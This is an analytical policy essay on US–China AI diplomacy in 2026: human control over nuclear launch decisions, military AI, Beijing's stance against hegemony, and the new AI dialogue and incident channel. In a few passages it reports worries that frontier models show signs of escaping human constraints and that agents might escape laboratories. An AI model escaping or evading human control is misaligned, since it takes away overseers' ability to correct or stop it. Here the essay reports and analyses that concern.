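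None of the nine Chinese texts traces Xi's phrase to the Lima statement. Xiao quotes the phrase from Xi's July speech but does not mention Lima. Qi, writing before that speech, comes closest by discussing the Lima statement immediately after China's general position on human control. But Qi presents the statement as an example of what Beijing and Washington have in common, not as the origin of China's position. Sun asks how people can keep control of "critical decision-making processes", but treats this as an ethical question separate from nuclear weapons.

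Some of the widening comes from loose paraphrase. Sun says the presidents agreed that nuclear weapons should always be under human control, and Qi says that humans must retain control over the weapons. Both drop the words "the decision to use", so their versions could be read as covering stages before and after the decision, which the Lima sentence does not cover. Scharre and Depp paraphrase the Chinese commitment in the same way. The Fudan researchers and 陈 keep the original wording.

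#### What would have to change

Neither government promised to extend the principle of human control beyond nuclear weapons, so advocates of extending it have to argue for it. A nuclear launch is unusually well suited to human control because it is a single decision that leaders almost never face, and a mistake would be irreversible. An identifiable person is also responsible for the decision and can refuse.

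Ordinary military operations have some of these features. In September 2026, CNN reported that an AI system used by American forces had wrongly identified a merchant ship as carrying nuclear material. According to 陈, the forces were preparing to intercept and board the ship when an officer looked again at the intelligence and found that the error came from an analyst's chatbot. The reasons for keeping people in charge of nuclear decisions apply here too, because acting on the error could have started a dangerous confrontation. But the Lima sentence would not have covered this case, and having a person in charge was not enough by itself, because the officer also had to check where the information had come from.

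A president can decline to order a nuclear strike, but no single decision keeps the development of AI under control. Companies decide every day what to train, what to test and which systems may act without asking permission. Human control over development would mean that people could notice when a system was doing something they did not want and could still stop it. The leaders use "human control" for two problems. In Lima the problem was who decides whether to use nuclear weapons, whereas in Xi's speeches it includes whether AI systems will keep doing what people tell them.

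The United States has deliberately kept its policies on nuclear and conventional weapons separate. SIPRI notes that Washington affirms "human control" in nuclear decision-making but prefers "human judgement" when conventional weapons are used. Under the Pentagon directive that Qi cites, autonomous weapons must allow commanders to exercise "appropriate levels" of that judgement. An officer might meet that standard by deciding carefully where and when to switch on a weapon that then selects its own targets. Trump did not adopt Xi's general language in September either. The headline of *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) contrasts Xi's call for safeguards with Trump's resistance to curbs.

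In an interview about the November 2026 meeting in Shenzhen, reported by AsiaOne, Bessent said both leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. The broadest of these promises would cover the launch of a single air-defence missile, while the narrowest might cover only the start of a campaign.

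"Involved" is also weaker than "in control", because it covers two arrangements that the Pentagon distinguishes. A human "in the loop" must select and authorise each target, while a human "on the loop" can stop an attack but does not have to approve it.

Even so, if Bessent described the understanding correctly, it is the strongest evidence that the Lima principle can extend to conventional weapons. It came from the same two governments and covers far more military activity than the Lima statement. Bessent called it one of the major achievements of Trump's trip and did not present it as building on Xi and Biden's statement. But new presidents often prefer an achievement of their own to an inherited one, so his silence about Lima is only weak evidence that the understanding did not build on it.

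#### Going deeper within nuclear command

The two governments could also keep the focus on nuclear weapons and make their promise more precise. Sun considers it unrealistic to ban AI altogether from nuclear command, control and communications, the network through which leaders receive warnings and send orders. Sun would instead have the two sides divide nuclear systems and possible conflicts into separate steps, identify the risks at each step, and agree on red lines. Sun warns against rushing into substantive talks on military questions and sees more room for cooperation on civilian AI. Sun, the Chinese author who values the Lima statement most, therefore expects fairly slow progress on military AI, the field the statement belongs to.

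Qi explains that red lines would be hard to draw because armed forces are embedding AI at many points in large systems where people and software work together. The problem is therefore wider than a machine "controlling the button".

American experts expect the same trend. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* predicts that states are likely to integrate AI into their nuclear command networks over the next decade and to rely on it more in making decisions. Scharre and Depp say the Pentagon is for now giving nuclear uses of AI a lower priority than planning and intelligence analysis, although work on AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command continues. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, recommends meaningful human control over nuclear "decision-making processes", which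 would cover much more than the final order to use nuclear weapons.

A red line in early warning might, for example, require officers to confirm an attack with a sensor that does not use the same AI system. The two governments could agree on such a rule without revealing how their software works. But a government that had planned to rely on a single system would have to change its plans, and the Lima statement has not yet shown that either would accept that.

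### The objection that the promise cost nothing

The main objection to treating the statement as a precedent is that neither side wanted machines to launch nuclear weapons. In May 2024 Paul Dean of the State Department publicly invited China and Russia to match what the United States, Britain and France had already promised, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. In August 2024 General Anthony Cotton, the commander of American nuclear forces, said those forces already prohibited AI from authorising nuclear operations (The Washington Times, 2024). Washington therefore gave up nothing in Lima, and Beijing seems to have given up little and faced only some awkwardness with Moscow.

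The objection is largely right. States that disagree about almost everything else in arms control have made similar promises, which suggests that such a promise constrains nobody's plans. The nuclear statement is therefore weak evidence of whether China would limit AI in its early-warning systems, or whether the United States would slow a military programme that gave it an advantage.

But a promise that requires little sacrifice can still be useful if the other side was unsure of the government's policy. Cotton told the same reporters that China and Russia might have no such prohibition. After Lima, the Americans at least had a public commitment from China. The promise may also come to require a real sacrifice. The ChinaTalk discussion raises the question of what happens when AI systems outperform people at tasks where governments have insisted on keeping a human in the loop. A government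 that made the promise when machines were clearly worse than people might regret it once its generals believed the machines were better.

Defenders of the statement can also reply that easy agreements build habits and channels that make harder ones possible. The best-known example is the hotline between Moscow and Washington. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages took hours to arrive, and Dong writes that one from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took close to twelve hours to receive and decode. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link for coded telegrams, which began operating that August.

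Neither side had to give up a weapon or change its policy to set up the Moscow–Washington hotline. Leaders still used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 and the 1971 war between India and Pakistan. Dong concedes that the hotline settled no fundamental Cold War dispute, but argues that it more than once gave leaders a few hours to avoid an irreversible decision.

In June 1998, during President Clinton's visit to Beijing, he and President Jiang Zemin announced that the United States and China would not aim strategic nuclear weapons at each other. The promise barely constrained either country, since each could re-aim its missiles within minutes and neither could check what the other had done. It led to no limits on weapons and no lasting negotiations about them. In 2026, according to Chatham House, China was still refusing to discuss the size of its arsenal.

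The hotline and the 1998 promise were made in different circumstances, so it is hard to isolate the effect of their design. Moscow and Washington had just come close to nuclear war and had an urgent reason to talk, whereas relations between Beijing and Washington soured less than a year after the 1998 promise, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Still, design probably mattered. The hotline had equipment, operators and an obvious use in a crisis, which gave officials a reason to maintain it when relations were poor, but the 1998 promise left them with nothing to do after the presidents announced it.

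The Lima statement resembles the 1998 promise more than the Cold War hotline. It created no office, procedure or regular meeting, and the official AI dialogue lapsed soon afterwards. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 is closer to the hotline. Qi and Dong both looked to the hotline for ideas about US–China communication, and Dong's essay does not mention Lima.

Qi also describes what information officials might exchange through such a channel during an incident involving military AI. Each side would report when the problem occurred, which sector it affected, how confident it was about who was responsible, whether someone might have faked the signals, and what it was doing to contain the problem. The aim would be to find out whether the danger was real and leave blame for later. Unlike the promise in Lima, this would require a sacrifice, because a government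 might have to tell its main rival, in the middle of a crisis, that one of its own military systems had failed.

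## Whether special duties for two states fit Beijing's opposition to hegemony

In March 2026 Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that China did not "subscribe to the logic that the world can be run by major countries", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi* (2026). In October he said that China and the United States had the capability and the responsibility to develop and govern AI well, and that they should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Wang was proposing that two countries discuss rules that would apply to more than 190.

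The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, because governments can discuss a rule without imposing it. But Beijing holds that all states are equal and that none should dominate, while the responsibility argument gives two states special duties. Whether these positions are compatible depends on what Beijing's doctrine forbids.

### What the doctrine forbids

China opposed hegemony long before it was strong enough to be accused of it. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, China and the United States agreed that neither should seek hegemony in the Asia-Pacific region, and that it would harm the world's peoples if one major country were to "collude with another against other countries". Two years later, Deng Xiaoping told the UN General Assembly that China was not a superpower and would never seek to be one. Beijing objected both to how each superpower of the time, the United States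 and the Soviet Union, treated weaker states and to the two of them deciding the world's affairs between themselves.

The complaint that a strong state coerces its neighbours is different from the complaint that two states decide matters that belong to everyone. Two polite and generous states could still decide those matters without coercing anyone.

*More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), a white paper that China's State Council Information Office published in June, asks major countries not to use their strength for "hegemonic, high-handed and abusive acts". It also opposes "dominance by a few countries" and warns that without sovereign equality, international relations would turn into a game among powers.

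The white paper elaborates on the Global Governance Initiative, which Xi launched in September 2025. Sovereign equality, the first of the initiative's five principles, gives every country, whatever its size or wealth, the right to "participate in, make decisions in and benefit from" global governance as an equal, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Concept Paper on the Global Governance Initiative* (2025). The right to make decisions is the most demanding part, because a government that receives free AI training from Beijing benefits from global governance without having made any decisions. The ministry also wants countries to write the rules for new fields such as AI by "extensive consensus" and to avoid arrangements that exclude anyone.

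Neither text gives all states the same duties, however. The ministry wants major countries "in particular" to take the lead in defending international law, and according to the white paper, the initiative's success depends partly on major countries' sense of responsibility. The doctrine is therefore about equal rights, and it already includes heavier duties for stronger states.

### The doctrine in China's AI proposals

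The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 was China's first full programme for governing AI internationally. The text, which China (2025) later submitted to a UN commission on science and technology, calls AI governance a task common to all countries. It gives every country equal rights to develop and use AI, regardless of size, strength or social system, and opposes exclusive groups that hold others back. But on military AI, it calls on all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible. Chinese diplomats repeated that formula in Seoul in 2024. Beijing's AI policy has therefore combined equal rights with unequal duties from the start, but the initiative does not name any pair of countries.

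In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, given at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi (2026) said that "as a responsible major country", China was committed to providing international public goods relating to AI. His examples were Chinese initiatives and a UN resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, which the General Assembly had adopted by consensus. He also said that no single country should develop AI as a solo performance, and called for "a symphony of international cooperation". Vaid (2026), in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, presents this as a challenge to American dominance. Xi's objection to a solo performance leaves room for two leading states, but his call for a symphony leaves little.

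The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier, also launched at the conference. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. WAICO is an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Its members commit themselves to the purposes of the UN Charter and to "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", a standard phrase in Chinese diplomacy. The ministry does not name the United States among the members. Xiao writes that some in Washington see WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on chip and AI supply chains.

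Beijing has also applied the word "hegemony" to AI. Xiao reports that when Bessent raised the idea of sanctions on Chinese AI companies in the summer of 2026, China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of double standards and "AI hegemonism". In this usage, a country practises hegemony by using its strength to keep others from advancing. Chinese officials have not addressed the awkwardness of asking a country they accuse of hegemonism to share a special duty with them.

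### The *Qiushi* essay

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's leading theory journal, published a long essay, signed Qing Yuan, on the difficulties of governing AI globally. It appeared less than two months after Xi told an audience at the White House that China and the United States had a responsibility to develop AI well and control it well. If that idea had become part of party doctrine, the essay was a natural place to explain it.

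Qing Yuan's essay never uses the word 霸权 (hegemony), gives major states no special duties and leaves out the US–China talks. It does contain the familiar grievances in milder terms. Qing Yuan writes that "certain countries" have imposed repeated export controls, bypassed the UN to form small clubs and ignored the main demands of the Global South. The essay mentions major powers as a group only once, where Qing Yuan says that trust between them keeps falling and that this has held back cooperation on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment. It treats great-power relations as an obstacle that "the international community" must overcome.

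Qing Yuan warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and could come to threaten human survival, and argues that no single country can control such risks. A supporter of the responsibility argument would add that the countries building those models have to act first. Qing Yuan does not make that argument, and instead recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and building trust from there.

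One passage suggests why the essay includes no special duties. Citing the World Bank, Qing Yuan says that a few developed countries hold 87% of large AI models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of the industry's venture capital. China calls itself a developing country, so it does not count itself in that group. The responsibility argument sets two leading AI states apart from all others, but Qing Yuan divides countries into rich and poor, and under that division China has no special duties.

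There is less reason to discuss Washington in an essay about multilateral governance than in a summit speech, so the omission does not prove that the party rejects the argument. Still, officials have made the argument most clearly to Americans. Xi made it at the White House, and Wang made it in October to the financier John Thornton and the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman. In Shanghai, where Xi announced help for developing countries, he spoke only of China's responsibility.

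### Beijing's answers to a "G2"

The American economist Fred Bergsten proposed a G2 in the mid-2000s, mainly to manage the world economy. Premier Wen Jiabao told President Barack Obama in 2009 that China disagreed with the idea. In 2012 State Councillor Dai Bingguo suggested a "C2" instead, with the C standing for coordination, in which the two countries would cooperate without claiming to run anything.

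Trump revived the term in October 2025, when he called his meeting with Xi in South Korea a "G2 meeting" and said the two countries could work together for their own benefit and the world's, ThePrint reports. Xi did not adopt the term, but he told Trump there that China and the United States could jointly shoulder their responsibility as major countries, which some heard as the same idea in Chinese vocabulary.

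Wang was firmer at his annual press conference on 8 March 2026. *China's FM rejects the idea of G2* (Meng, Xu-Pan and Gao, 2026) reports that he was answering a question from the American broadcaster NBC. Wang agreed that China and the United States had a significant impact on the world, but reminded reporters how many other countries there were. He said that great-power rivalry and rival blocs had always brought disaster, and that China would not take the old path of "seeking hegemony as its strength grows". Caixin's *China's Top Diplomat Rejects 'G2' World Order Ahead of Trump's Planned Visit* (2026) treats the answer as a rejection of any framework in which the two countries govern the world together.

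Wang rejected joint rule by the United States and China, but nothing he said ruled out cooperation between them. In the same answer, he said that major countries, having more resources and capabilities, should be "more generous" and "shoulder more responsibilities". Beijing evidently sees no conflict between refusing a G2 and accepting extra duties alongside Washington.

Chinese scholars who argue for AI talks tend to avoid the term "G2". Fu, Xiao and Sun and Sun all give the two countries a leading part, but none of them calls this a G2. Fu comes closest to addressing the conflict with sovereign equality. Her essay assigns the "two foremost nations" significant governance responsibilities and later praises the Global Governance Initiative, whose first principle is sovereign equality. She writes that neither country can monopolise technological progress, but she does not explain how two states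 can have a special role among equals. A May 2026 essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations went further than hers and described what is in most respects a G2, though not by that name. It held that only these two countries could lead the others to an effective framework.

### Bull's bargain

The Australian scholar Hedley Bull thought that special duties and special rights go together. In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), he gives three conditions for calling states great powers. There must be two or more of them with comparable status, so that they form a kind of club. They must be in the front rank of military strength. Other states must recognise them as having special rights and duties, and their own leaders and peoples must accept these too.

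For Bull, great powers have a special right to help settle questions that affect the peace and security of the whole international system, and a special duty to adjust their own policies in light of that managerial role. Strength alone does not make a state a great power. Bull denied the title to Napoleonic France and Nazi Germany because neither accepted such a role.

Bull distinguishes between how great powers manage their relations with each other and how they use their superiority over other states. The first includes controlling crises and limiting wars, and the second can take the form of a condominium, or joint rule. US–China talks on AI accidents would be crisis management, while a G2 would be a condominium. The distinction is useful because Beijing's doctrine does not forbid two rivals from keeping their own disputes under control.

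Bull also explained that great powers seldom spell out their special rights because states have built international society on the rejection of hierarchy, and a full statement of those rights would provoke more resentment than the system could bear. Wang is under much the same constraint, so he can say publicly that major countries should do more than others but not that they should have a greater say in decisions.

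Yet China itself holds special rights, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council with a veto and as one of the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises. The concept paper on the Global Governance Initiative presents the Security Council seat as one of China's credentials, alongside its status as "the biggest developing country". Beijing can defend the veto on the grounds that UN members accepted it with the Charter. In practice, then, its opposition to hegemony applies to privileges that a state takes for itself, not to those that other states have granted by treaty, and no treaty has granted China and the United States any privilege over AI.

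### Duties without privileges

Under Wang's March answer, major countries would do more, pay more and obey the rules more carefully but get nothing in return, which would break Bull's link. He had made a similar point to reporters a year earlier, saying that a major country should "honor its international obligations and fulfill its due responsibilities", according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China pledges to provide certainty as world grapples with turbulence* (2025).

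Special duties fit well with Beijing's opposition to hegemony when they concern what each government does at home. If Beijing makes Chinese companies test their models and protect them from theft, no other country loses any say in its own affairs. The same is true if Beijing warns Jakarta that a dangerous system has escaped. The United States could do the same without anyone accusing it of hegemony.

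Special duties fit Beijing's opposition to hegemony less well when they involve setting rules, because carrying them out can give the two governments influence over other countries, whether or not they want it. Suppose Washington and Beijing agree on a test that shows whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and require it for every model on sale in either country. A company in São Paulo would then have to pass the test or lose access to the two largest AI markets. Even if the test is excellent and nobody has threatened Brazil, Brazil had no part in writing it.

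A defender of Wang could answer that large markets always have this effect. The European Union's data privacy rules changed companies' behaviour worldwide, and few people called that hegemony. But those rules came from one jurisdiction, and companies could compare them with American and Chinese alternatives. If the two leading AI states wrote a rule together, companies would have no rival standard of similar weight.

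### Talks that feed into the United Nations

Another Chinese answer is that the two governments would prepare proposals and leave the decisions to all countries. The Foreign Ministry took this position in September 2026, when it welcomed talks with Washington but still called the UN the main channel. The two governments could take such proposals to the UN, where the General Assembly in 2025 set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all members.

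Climate diplomacy shows that two powers can propose terms without imposing them on other states. In November 2014, Xi and Obama announced their countries' emissions plans together in Beijing. They also agreed on wording that said countries' duties should differ "in light of different national circumstances". Thirteen months later, negotiators from nearly 200 parties put almost the same words into the Paris Agreement. China and the United States had found a compromise that the larger group had not, and the larger group was free to change or reject it.

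The history of nuclear weapons is less encouraging. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the NPT to a disarmament committee in Geneva. Other states won some changes, and the General Assembly endorsed the treaty the following year by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. But the treaty let five states keep nuclear weapons and forbade everyone else to acquire them. China was one of the five, but its state media called the treaty a fraud by the two superpowers to protect their nuclear monopoly, and Beijing did not join until 1992.

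So a UN vote does not by itself turn a two-power plan into an agreement among equals. Under the climate compromise, the two sponsors accepted obligations themselves and other countries set their own targets, while the nuclear draft placed the heaviest obligations on countries that had not written it. If China and the United States proposed that nobody else should build the most powerful models, Beijing would be sponsoring the kind of treaty it once denounced.

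Taking joint US–China proposals to the UN also faces practical obstacles. Qing Yuan concedes that the UN, despite its authority, struggles to coordinate AI governance, and that countries often need years to agree on a single technical standard. Some of what Washington and Beijing have to discuss is also secret. Joint proposals would need American consent too, and in September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". China could still take its own proposals to the UN, but it could not promise that joint ones would reach it.

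### Duties paid in help

The remaining Chinese answer is that the two leading states should fulfil their duty by helping poorer ones. Sun and Sun call this a "common responsibility" of both governments. They argue that cheap labour helped China to grow, but automation may prevent countries such as Cambodia and Tanzania from growing the same way, because investors will prefer places that have already automated. They want China and the United States to train researchers from developing countries, build computing facilities with those countries and share access to computing power. They also want the recipients' own AI industries to become able to operate independently.

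In Shanghai, Xi offered people from developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. He also said China would set up centres for applying AI with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Arab League, and give 30 countries access to MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system.

Such help fits Beijing's opposition to hegemony better than anything else on offer, because it aims to serve poorer countries rather than manage them. It is also modest, since 5,000 places spread over roughly 130 developing countries come to seven or eight a year for each. Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026) finds a similar gap in the June white paper between China's global ambitions and its financial restraint.

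Help can also bring back the influence Beijing says it does not want. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, describes WAICO as a way to steer the Global South towards Chinese AI technology. Schaefer expects the offer to appeal to countries that cannot afford the best American models and distrust institutions they did not help to build. A government whose hospitals run on free Chinese models may hesitate to vote against China. Many countries would gladly accept this bargain without coercion, but aid that leaves a country dependent on one supplier is hard to reconcile with equal standing. Sun and Sun's point about independent operation therefore matters more than the number of training places.

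Most importantly, help of this kind addresses a different problem. The responsibility argument rests mainly on the danger that a powerful AI system built in California or Hangzhou might harm people elsewhere. A weather-warning system for Malawi is worth having, but it doesn't reduce that danger, so providing one doesn't release either government from its duty of caution.

### The comparison with climate law

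Beijing can point to climate policy for an example of special duties among equal states. Under the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", which China has defended for more than three decades, all countries must protect the climate, but those that caused more of the damage and have more resources must do more. Under the UN climate convention of 1992, developed countries should take the lead, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions targets only for them.

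Nobody calls the principle hegemony, because the countries with heavier duties get no extra votes. UN climate conferences decide by consensus, so Germany has more obligations than Fiji but no greater formal right to decide. States also wrote these different duties into a treaty that almost all of them joined. This arrangement is the strongest evidence that Wang's duties without privileges are possible.

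The comparison with climate law fails because China claims a lighter share of responsibility there, but claims to be one of the two countries with the heaviest responsibility on AI. Climate law treats China as a developing country, although it has been the largest annual emitter since the mid-2000s. When governments agreed in Baku in 2024 to raise 300 billion dollars a year for poorer countries, they asked developed countries to take the lead and only encouraged countries such as China to contribute.

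Beijing has not reconciled special duties for two states with its opposition to hegemony. In a concept paper, the Foreign Ministry asks developed countries to "provide more resources and public goods" and developing countries to work together and do their best. Because China calls itself a developing country, applying this literally to AI would give Italy heavier duties than China, though no Italian company builds frontier models. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, calls Beijing's claim to belong to the developing world "stubborn" and "increasingly strained".

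China could reply that a country can lead in AI and still be fairly poor. Income per person in China is less than a fifth of the American figure, which is a fair reason to ask China for less money but not to accept less care from its laboratories. The climate principle mixes these two kinds of duty because cutting emissions is itself expensive, whereas a safety test costs little compared with training a frontier model. On AI, Beijing could agree to take full precautions while contributing a smaller share of the aid.

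The case for unequal climate duties relies heavily on scientists' estimates of how much carbon each country has emitted since the industrial revolution. AI has no such record of past damage, so any division of duties has to rest on present capability and future risk, which governments will dispute. The climate convention also put about 40 countries in its more heavily burdened group. An AI agreement faithful to the same principle would use a sliding scale, with Britain, France, South Korea and others in the middle, rather than separate two countries from the rest of the world.

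### The view from third countries

Bull's test for great powers includes recognition by other countries, so it matters whether they want China and the United States to take on this role. Governments have said more about who should govern AI in general than about the bilateral talks. Their statements suggest that many would welcome talks that reduce the danger but would resent it if the two countries used them to settle the rules for governing AI.

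At the opening of the Shanghai conference, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that every nation needs a seat at the table, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). This applies equally to an arrangement between Washington and Beijing, although his hosts could hear it as a criticism of Washington. In the same article, Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praises China's leadership in setting up WAICO and says it could help shape the future of AI worldwide. But he was endorsing Chinese leadership inside a body where Kazakhstan is a founding member, which does not mean he would accept decisions that China reaches with another country.

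Judging by WAICO's membership, that endorsement extends to 29 countries, about 15% of the UN's members. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Schaefer wants to see a broader range of countries join before judging that WAICO has real momentum.

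Some American allies fear being caught between the United States and China. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that middle powers had to act together, because those without a place at the table would be on the menu. The Chinese white paper used the same image five months later, warning that anyone at the dining table today "could appear on the menu tomorrow". Beijing and Ottawa were both speaking up for countries that great powers ignore. But Carney also said Canada was working on AI with other democracies so that it would not have to choose "between hegemons and hyperscalers" (the companies that run the largest data centres), and the plural "hegemons" could include China.

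Scholars outside the two countries are more favourable to talks. Chatham House and the mostly British and American group behind a 2025 study of dialogue topics both favoured US–China cooperation, but neither treated it as a substitute for wider agreement. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) propose a framework centred on the UN. They argue that national and regional rules cannot easily constrain AI because data and models cross borders. They also make equality between countries and fair representation central to the plan. Zeng Yi works in Beijing and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh at Cambridge, and the contributors include specialists from Brazil, Germany, Russia and Sri Lanka. The World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation, published the report. Chinese staff did most of the drafting, and the foreign contributors do not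 speak for their governments.

In the DigiChina forum, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin raises a different doubt, about what Chinese officials mean by "control". They use the word for several things, including political control and a preference for domestic technology. Arcesati notes that Xi's Shanghai speech contained his first known reference to losing control of AI in particular, but finds it unclear whether he shares foreign researchers' worry about systems that pursue their own goals. If Washington and Beijing understood the word differently, they might set a rule for other countries that neither could explain.

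Countries outside the pair have also written their own rules, through the summits on military AI and the 2025 UN resolution on nuclear command. China and the United States each withheld support from some of that work. So other governments have shown no sign of giving the two leading AI states the special rights that, in Bull's account, normally come with special duties.

### The versions that fit

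The responsibility argument fits Beijing's opposition to hegemony as long as the two governments take on burdens themselves and leave other countries free to make their own decisions. It fits less well as the two move from limiting their own conduct to telling other countries what to do.

| What China and the United States would do | Who would have to comply | Fit with Beijing's doctrine |
|---|---|---|
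| Test and secure their own companies' models, and warn others of accidents | Each of the two | Consistent |
| Agree on limits for their own laboratories or armed forces | The two | Consistent, unless the limits harm others who had no hearing |
| Draft proposals that all UN members can amend or reject | Every state that agrees | Consistent, if the sponsors bind themselves too |
| Make foreign developers meet a joint standard | Anyone who sells in either market | Inconsistent with the equal right to make decisions |
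| Decide which other countries may build powerful models | Everyone else | Hegemony in Beijing's own sense |

Xi's sentence at the White House fits Beijing's opposition to hegemony well, because he claimed no authority over anyone else's AI. The claim that only these two countries can lead the rest to a framework fits much less well, because it makes other governments followers before they have had a say. Wang's October remark is ambiguous. It is consistent with his March answer if he meant that the two governments would discuss global rules and then bring them to the UN as a draft. If he meant that they would put the rules into force first and then invite others to conform, he was describing the G2 that he rejected.

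A US–China agreement to restrict open models would be a hard test of Beijing's opposition to hegemony. Bessent's priority in May was to keep powerful AI away from criminals and terrorists, and the strongest Chinese models are free for anyone to download. Arcesati mentions media reports that Beijing may restrict foreign access to some of them. If Beijing agreed with Washington to stop their release, it would formally be restraining only its own companies, and its reasons might be very good. But developers in Nairobi and Jakarta would lose tools they had built their businesses on because of a bargain between the two countries with the richest AI industries. Under Beijing's own definition of sovereign equality, Kenya and Indonesia would have a right to take part in that decision before it took effect.

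## Whether the two governments have acted on the claim of responsibility

If China and the United States have special duties on AI, those duties include talking to each other and restraining their own dangerous conduct. The two governments made real progress on talking in 2026, when Trump and Xi met in May, September and November and their officials held the first formal AI talks since Geneva in 2024. They have made much less visible progress on restraint, because neither has publicly agreed in these talks to give up anything it wanted to do with AI.

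### The May agreement and the September talks in New York

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start a dialogue on AI, which trade and economic officials had helped to prepare. The first session took place four months later.

That session took place during trade talks in New York on 20 September, four days before Xi was due at the White House. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent and Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in space lent by JPMorgan at its headquarters. All four were more senior than the mid-level officials who met in Geneva, but they deal with trade and the economy, whereas the Geneva delegations had included security and technology officials.

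Bessent proposed that each government alert the other to AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He presented this as a communication channel rather than a treaty, and said it was important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the top two AI powers. Greer said export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were excluded, although Beijing has consistently wanted to reopen them. The Chinese side was more reserved. Li called the talks "not bad", and Xinhua's summary listed AI among the subjects without addressing the American proposal.

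The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue, including an emergency hotline, and that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months, according to the Hong Kong site Now Finance. Beijing had not yet confirmed this. On 24 September its Commerce Ministry said that He and Bessent had led the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, Wallstreetcn reports. The two governments had held AI talks before, outside that mechanism. The ministry added that follow-up work would go through the same mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This gives the AI talks a regular channel, but they could end if the trade talks break down.

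### The agreement during Xi's state visit

As Xi's visit ended, both governments announced an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. Both said the dialogue would cover AI's risks and benefits. Their texts differed more in 2023, when China's summary of the Woodside meeting left out the risks. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported the agreement to foreign readers in four short paragraphs.

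The two governments' official texts, both quoted in the ChinaTechNews article *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still differ on the dialogue's status and the timing of its next exchange. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) says the countries "established" the dialogue and would hold the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council wrote that they had agreed on its establishment and would hold the next exchange "in November 2026". Only the American wording would have allowed the exchange to take place in October.

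The two governments also used different names for the technology. The White House wrote of "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term for AI, and said both sides had agreed to use it, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The State Council's English text kept "AI". Most researchers use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than any person, so a Chinese official who understood "SI incident" in that sense might not count an ordinary accident with an AI agent as one.

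The largest gap in the agreement is that it doesn't define which incidents the channel covers. Berkowitz notes that neither the kinds of incident nor the notifications each side would give are clear. A government might have to report any AI agent that escapes from a laboratory, or only one that damages something abroad. It might have to report the theft of a powerful model, or be free to keep that secret. The two governments' published statements on the channel include no threshold for incidents, no deadline for opening the channel and no obligation to use it.

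CBS News reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The summit brought no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

### The Shenzhen meeting and the November round

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, rather than for AI specifically.

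A fuller Chinese-language account from Xinhua includes Trump's answer, in which he said the two sides should cooperate more on superintelligence (超级智能), farm products and energy. Xinhua used 超级智能 only for Trump's remarks and kept the ordinary Chinese term for AI, 人工智能, for Xi's.

Neither account mentions the AI dialogue, the incident channel, any shared responsibility, or the understanding about military decisions that Bessent described after the meeting. That understanding would be the most far-reaching AI commitment of the year, but without Chinese confirmation it rests on an American official's description.

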